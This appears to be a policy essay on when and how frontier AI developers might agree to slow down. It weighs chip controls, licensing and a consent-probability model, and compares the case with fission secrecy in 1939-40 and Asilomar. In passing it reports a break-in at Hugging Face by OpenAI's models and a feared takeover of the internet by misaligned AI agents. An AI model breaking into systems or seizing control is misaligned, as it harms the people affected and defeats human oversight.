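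The controls would need constant tightening. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and better methods cut that sixfold each year, the reporting threshold would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After two and a half years it would be close to 10^24, the limit on training that Scher and colleagues proposed for a worldwide treaty. Each reduction would bring more harmless customers under supervision.

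Smuggling is also a problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

**Licensing** would require a developer to get a government's permission before a large training run or a risky experiment. As a law, it would bind new developers without their consent. But it wouldn't bind developers in other countries, and it can miss some domestic ones too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but apparently doesn't cover open-source ones.

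Extending a licence to open-weight models would mean giving up some of their benefits. One argument Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has made for open models is that his company used one, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models.

For an American entrant, published entry conditions and help with compliance look like the best start, with a licensing requirement for any developer that refuses to comply. The first two measures are inexpensive and leave the newcomer free to compete. Chip and cloud controls make more sense against foreign developers that domestic licensing can't reach, but their effect will fade. Members that rely on these controls for a long slowdown will probably need an agreement with those developers' governments eventually.

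### Signs that entry is undoing an agreement

Members should watch for several changes:

- **The followers' lag shrinks.** The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, had measured a lag in hacking ability of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, before it arrived at four to seven months for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's later figure came from a different test, and members need to use the same test every time to tell a trend from a change of method.
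- **Outsiders don't slow down when members do.** Their progress then depends less on copying than the members assumed, and the agreement can't last as long as planned.
- **A training run at the agreed limit becomes cheap.** If a start-up could pay for one with a single round of investment, the members should expect company.
- **Newcomers join only in return for exemptions.** The membership list grows while the agreement gets weaker.
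- **Members start to blame outsiders.** A developer that wants to leave will probably first ask for an exception, on the ground that somebody else is catching up.
- **Members' share of the world's computing power falls.** Outsiders may then be preparing runs that won't show up in test scores for months.

Test scores can also raise false alarms. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to see how soon they could detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress. They usually needed two or three months, but their method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If an outsider's scores jump suddenly, members should therefore review the evidence before anyone abandons the agreement. They could decide in advance what would trigger that review, such as an outsider coming within three months of the frontier on two different tests.

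## Deciding when to seek an ambitious agreement

Having fewer leading developers was not enough to produce a slowdown in 2023. At the end of that year, three or four developers were within six months of the frontier, compared with five or six in late 2026. Tens of thousands of people asked for a slowdown in 2023, and no leading developer paused. Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, but he still thinks the earlier request made little sense.

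### The dispute about 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. It asked every AI company to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It said the pause should be verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose it if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly.

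The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued for a pause partly on the grounds that the companies concerned were "a very small pool of actors". It suggested that they might welcome a pause but that competitive pressure kept them from stopping, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

Nine days later, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wouldn't commit to a pause. Hassabis has since explained that he didn't sign because only the signatories would have stopped and nobody would have monitored them. He also argued that chips would have kept improving, so a long pause could have ended with a sudden jump in capability.

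Amodei objects that nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause leaves researchers with the models they already have, and he thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

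The letter's backers had already proposed that, during the pause, developers and independent experts write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, and governments set up regulators and begin tracking large concentrations of computing power. None of this work requires a model that can deceive anyone. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the work would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would help build the political will for it. When the six months were up, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in a press release that companies conceded a pause might be needed but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

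His complaint still looks right. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed, said that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately. Three years of work could have produced some of them. But developers didn't need to stop training to start that work, and Amodei is probably right that a six-month pause would have taught alignment researchers little. In 2023, failing to prepare for a later slowdown was a bigger mistake than not pausing.

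Self-interest may also explain Amodei's change of mind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Similar suspicions apply to Musk, who signed the 2023 letter in the year he founded xAI, when a pause at OpenAI would have suited him. One company's opinion about timing is therefore weak evidence, though both men may still be right about the danger.

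### What an early start gains

An early agreement has fewer members, and they have less to lose. Anthropic now spends over 20 times as much on computing in a quarter as it did in the whole of 2023, and much of its future spending is already committed. Karpf notes that Anthropic is telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. People who buy shares on that basis will expect growth, so a slowdown could soon disappoint stock-market investors, not just a few private backers as it would have in 2023.

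Habits are also easier to set early. A company that has always waited two weeks before using a new model for research plans its work around the wait. Adding the same wait later disrupts schedules that staff already depend on. In Weber's experiments, some groups that started small kept up a high standard as they grew, while groups that started large never did.

Negotiation also takes time. The regional trade agreements described earlier took 28 months on average. If developers needed only half as long, talks that began when a danger became obvious would finish more than a year later.

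One reason to wait is that negotiators might choose bad terms. For example, negotiators who had used up their influence on a perplexity limit in 2023 would have had to start again once developers found other ways to improve their models.

A false alarm can also make the next warning easier to dismiss. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that three years had passed since the 2023 letter and "humans are still around". The argument is poor, because the letter hadn't predicted otherwise, but it is easy to make. The damage seems limited, however, since by September the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had all supported a slower pace.

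### A two-date model

Suppose four developers could make an agreement now, or ten could make one later. Everyone must consent, and each does so independently with a probability of 90%. The chance of agreement is then 66% now and 35% later. If restraint is worth V₁ now and V₂ later, waiting pays only if

V₂ / V₁ > 0.66 / 0.35, or about 1.9

Restraint might be worth more later, either because the systems are more dangerous by then or because researchers have learned how to use the time it provides. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

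| Assumption | Chance of agreement now | Chance of agreement in time, if they wait | Waiting pays if later restraint is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers now, ten later, 90% consent | 66% | 35% | 1.9 times as much |
| Only one more developer arrives | 66% | 59% | 1.1 times |
| Each consents with a probability of 70% | 24% | 3% | 8.5 times |
| All reach the same verdict half the time | 78% | 62% | 1.2 times |
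| Consent rises from 70% now to 90% later | 24% | 35% | 0.7 times |
| 30% chance that waiting proves too late | 66% | 24% | 2.7 times |

At the recent rate of about one more developer every 18 months, going from four to ten would take nine years. An 18-month wait would add one developer, and restraint would have to be worth only 11% more later to justify it. Waiting is a bigger obstacle to a long slowdown, which also needs the followers to take part.

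Developers' willingness to consent can easily matter more than their number. If each of today's four developers has less than a 77% chance of consenting, they are less likely to all agree than ten developers who each have a 90% chance. The risk that waiting proves too late also matters. With one new developer, a 30% risk raises the threshold from 1.1 to 1.6.

In the dispute about 2023, the model's threshold is only 1.2, since there were four developers then and there are six now. If Amodei is right that a pause would have been almost useless in 2023, waiting was clearly better, no matter how much harder the extra developers have made agreement. His critics have to argue that early restraint had some other value, such as time to build institutions.

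The analysis so far assumes that the developers get only one attempt. Suppose instead that they can try now and, if that fails, try again later with the same 35% chance of success, and that an early agreement would replace a later one. Waiting is then better only if later restraint is worth at least 2.9 times as much as early restraint. If an early failure makes developers more sceptical, lowering each one's chance of consenting later from 90% to 80%, the threshold is still 2.1.

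Reaching an early agreement that turns out to be pointless could do more harm than failing to reach one. If it reduced later consent as much as a failed attempt would, the chance of a second agreement would fall from 35% to 11%, and the developers would have gained nothing from the first.

### Signing now for restraint later

Even without slowing down now, developers can prepare to do so later. They can build contacts and ways to check compliance, and agree on triggers, which are events that would oblige them to slow down.

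A promise to slow down only if a certain danger proves real can win over a developer that would refuse to slow down immediately. Suppose the developer gives up 10 by slowing down, and avoids a loss of 40 if the danger is real, which has a 20% chance. Slowing down now avoids an average loss of 8, less than the 10 it gives up. If the developer can find out whether the danger is real before it has to slow down, the promise still avoids an average loss of 8, but the developer gives up only 2 on average.

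Triggers don't remove the difficulty of getting many developers to agree. Suppose four founders are asked to sign today and six newcomers must accept the terms before the trigger is reached. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten join is again 35%. The early work helps only if it makes developers more willing to join. If shared tests and a good record raise each developer's chance of agreeing to 95%, the chance that all ten join rises to 60%. This option then beats an immediate agreement if later restraint is worth at least 1.1 times as much as restraint now.

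Members also have to keep their promises. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of backing out when the trigger is reached, the chance that all of them join and comply falls from 60% to 36%, and nearly all the gain disappears. The record of keeping such promises is poor, since most leading companies have already moved thresholds they set for themselves.

An outside evaluator should therefore decide whether the members have reached a trigger. The trigger could be a failed test for dangerous abilities, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, or a finding that AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research. The agreement should also require a developer that hasn't run the test or won't share the result to slow down until it has done both. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid the trigger would be to avoid the test.

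People who disagree about when to pause can still support this kind of preparation. Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now, but he supports efforts that bring a pause closer because the world is so far from being able to carry one out. One reason Schulman gave for signing *Pacing the Frontier* is that it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A developer that knows its rivals think this has less reason to expect them to refuse to coordinate.

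Acting before the preparations are finished may still make sense. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post from 2023, argued that a US moratorium on training runs beyond the state of the art would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at home and no progress on enforcement abroad. A law can start with these gaps because companies can't decline to join, whereas a voluntary agreement with the same gaps would probably lose members.

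### Fission research, 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop a dangerous line of research from spreading while very few people were working on it. He had worried since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make enormously powerful bombs possible. In 1935 he predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

He learned of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons, which split further atoms. The historian Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that only two groups were then running the key experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

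Szilard's first approach resembled an agreement with a trigger. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they decided to. No cable came for eight weeks. The French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and his friends then proposed a fuller scheme, in which physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Columbia held back its papers, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists offered support. Even Enrico Fermi, who thought secrecy was wrong, agreed to accept a majority decision.

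Joliot replied on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late" because, he said, an American news service had already reported the discovery. Szilard explained the next day that the report described a different and harmless effect, but Joliot still decided to publish. He and his colleagues opposed secrecy on principle, feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the pact, and doubted that everyone would keep it. As far as they knew, the pact's only backers were two refugees who were marginal members of the Columbia group.

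On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

A year later a larger group succeeded. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask American journal editors to send it papers on fission before printing them. Authors would get credit later, with the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

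Szilard had meanwhile persuaded individual scientists to hold back important work. This included a paper that helped lead to plutonium, which later fuelled one of the first atomic bombs, and a result showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon wouldn't work and turned to a much scarcer material.

The number of groups involved explains little of this difference. The first attempt failed because one of two key groups refused, while the second worked with many more laboratories. By June 1940 the German army was defeating France, and physicists who had rejected secrecy six months earlier now accepted it. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had been withholding their results since the war began, so Breit had only the Americans to persuade. He also had an official position and the help of the journals,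 through which nearly all the results had to pass.

Secrecy could protect only some of the knowledge. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery, found that the possibility of a hugely destructive bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939. The later agreement was still useful because important details remained unpublished.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Molecular biologists faced a similar choice when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

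The group of scientists involved grew over the next three years. In April 1974 Berg and six others met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that July they asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Most other research could continue, and an international meeting would discuss what to do next.

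Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes angry arguments over which experiments were dangerous and how securely laboratories should contain them. On the last morning, Berg called for a vote on a provisional statement, and only four or five people voted against it.

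If 150 people each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in seven million. Berg didn't need unanimity, because the next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. This gave even the scientists who had voted against it a strong reason to comply.

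It also helped that the people who asked for the pause were giving up experiments of their own, that their request was narrow, and that a follow-up meeting was already planned for early 1975. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government control, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement themselves.

Commercial pressure existed, but it was weaker than in AI today. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes at the time. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The same pause might have been much harder to arrange two years later.

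Asilomar also complicates Amodei's argument, because it shows that a pause can be useful before anyone understands the danger, provided there are precautions to design. Nobody understood the hazards in 1974, and the pause ruled out the experiments that could have revealed them. The scientists still used the time well, comparing what different specialists knew and setting levels of containment. At the meeting, one group worked on designing a gene-carrying virus that would be safer if it escaped.

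The alarm turned out to be largely exaggerated. In 1977 experts dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory bacterium could easily become a dangerous germ, but the rules stayed much the same until the end of 1978. By then scientists had faced years of public anger and attempts to ban their work. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Berg didn't want to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. An early agreement needs a way to relax its rules as evidence arrives, or its members will be less willing to sign the next one.

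### What number explains

| Attempt | Parties | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two key groups, and several other laboratories | Delay publication | Paris refused, and the others published |
| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories and journals | Send papers to a committee first | The committee controlled publication within weeks |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Seven proposers, then about 150 people at a meeting | Defer two kinds of experiment, then follow containment rules | Everyone observed the pause, and the NIH adopted the rules |
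| AI pause, 2023 | Three or four key developers | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Nobody paused |

The attempts with the fewest key parties failed, while those with many more succeeded. Four attempts are too few to show that the number of parties doesn't matter, and none of the scientists had to answer to anything like an AI company's investors. But having few parties clearly wasn't enough to secure an agreement in 1939 or 2023.

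The 2023 letter lacked most of what helped Breit and Berg. It came from outside the leading companies, and no funder or journal could make those companies comply. It also asked them to give up their main product line for six months without defining "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested defining it by a limit on training compute. The letter would probably have failed in much the same way with twice as many developers.

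The 2026 statement came from inside the companies, in contrast to 2023. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes this contrast plain by calling the signatories "insiders". Their request was also easier to accept, because they asked for tools and left the decision to slow down for later. In both respects, the 2026 statement is closer to Berg's approach.

### Signs that the time is right

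An organiser can't observe the probability that a developer will consent, but can look for signs that it has risen.

| Sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders and followers both want restraint | In general terms, but no leading developer has named a limit it would accept if the others did |
| Companies accept losses of their own | OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training |
| Outsiders can check every key developer | Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is no common system |
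| Somebody can bind a developer that refuses | State lawmakers are willing, but President Trump opposes a slowdown |
| Members know how they would use the time | Researchers have plenty to study, but no agreed test of when they have learned enough |

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving a limited group of users access. The pause was short, but the company gave up training time. OpenAI's Pachocki was also unusually frank for a chief scientist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

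A serious incident can create a brief opportunity for an ambitious agreement. Amodei says that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws called recent AI behaviour "a warning shot to us all". This attention tends to fade, so an organiser should have a draft agreement ready before the next incident.

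These signs are much better than in 2023, and they support seeking an agreement now on waiting periods, outside checks and triggers. They are less encouraging for an immediate long slowdown, because the US government opposes one and nobody has proposed a number that several developers accept.

### Signs that the time has passed

The clearest sign would be an open-weight model with the capability that the agreement was meant to contain, since nobody could withdraw it.

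Another would be a leader that pulls further ahead every month because its AI is speeding up its own research. Threats to retaliate against a breach would then stop working. Faster research makes slow talks more dangerous. If capabilities advance at twice their earlier speed, as much progress happens during 18 months of negotiation as used to happen in three years. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If that is even roughly right, the speed of progress is a much stronger reason to hurry than the arrival of one more developer.

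A developer may also use "it is too late" as a convenient excuse to refuse an agreement. Organisers should ask exactly what has already spread and what an agreement could still protect. Joliot refused partly because of a mistaken news report, and even after he published, American physicists kept the results on carbon and plutonium from Germany.
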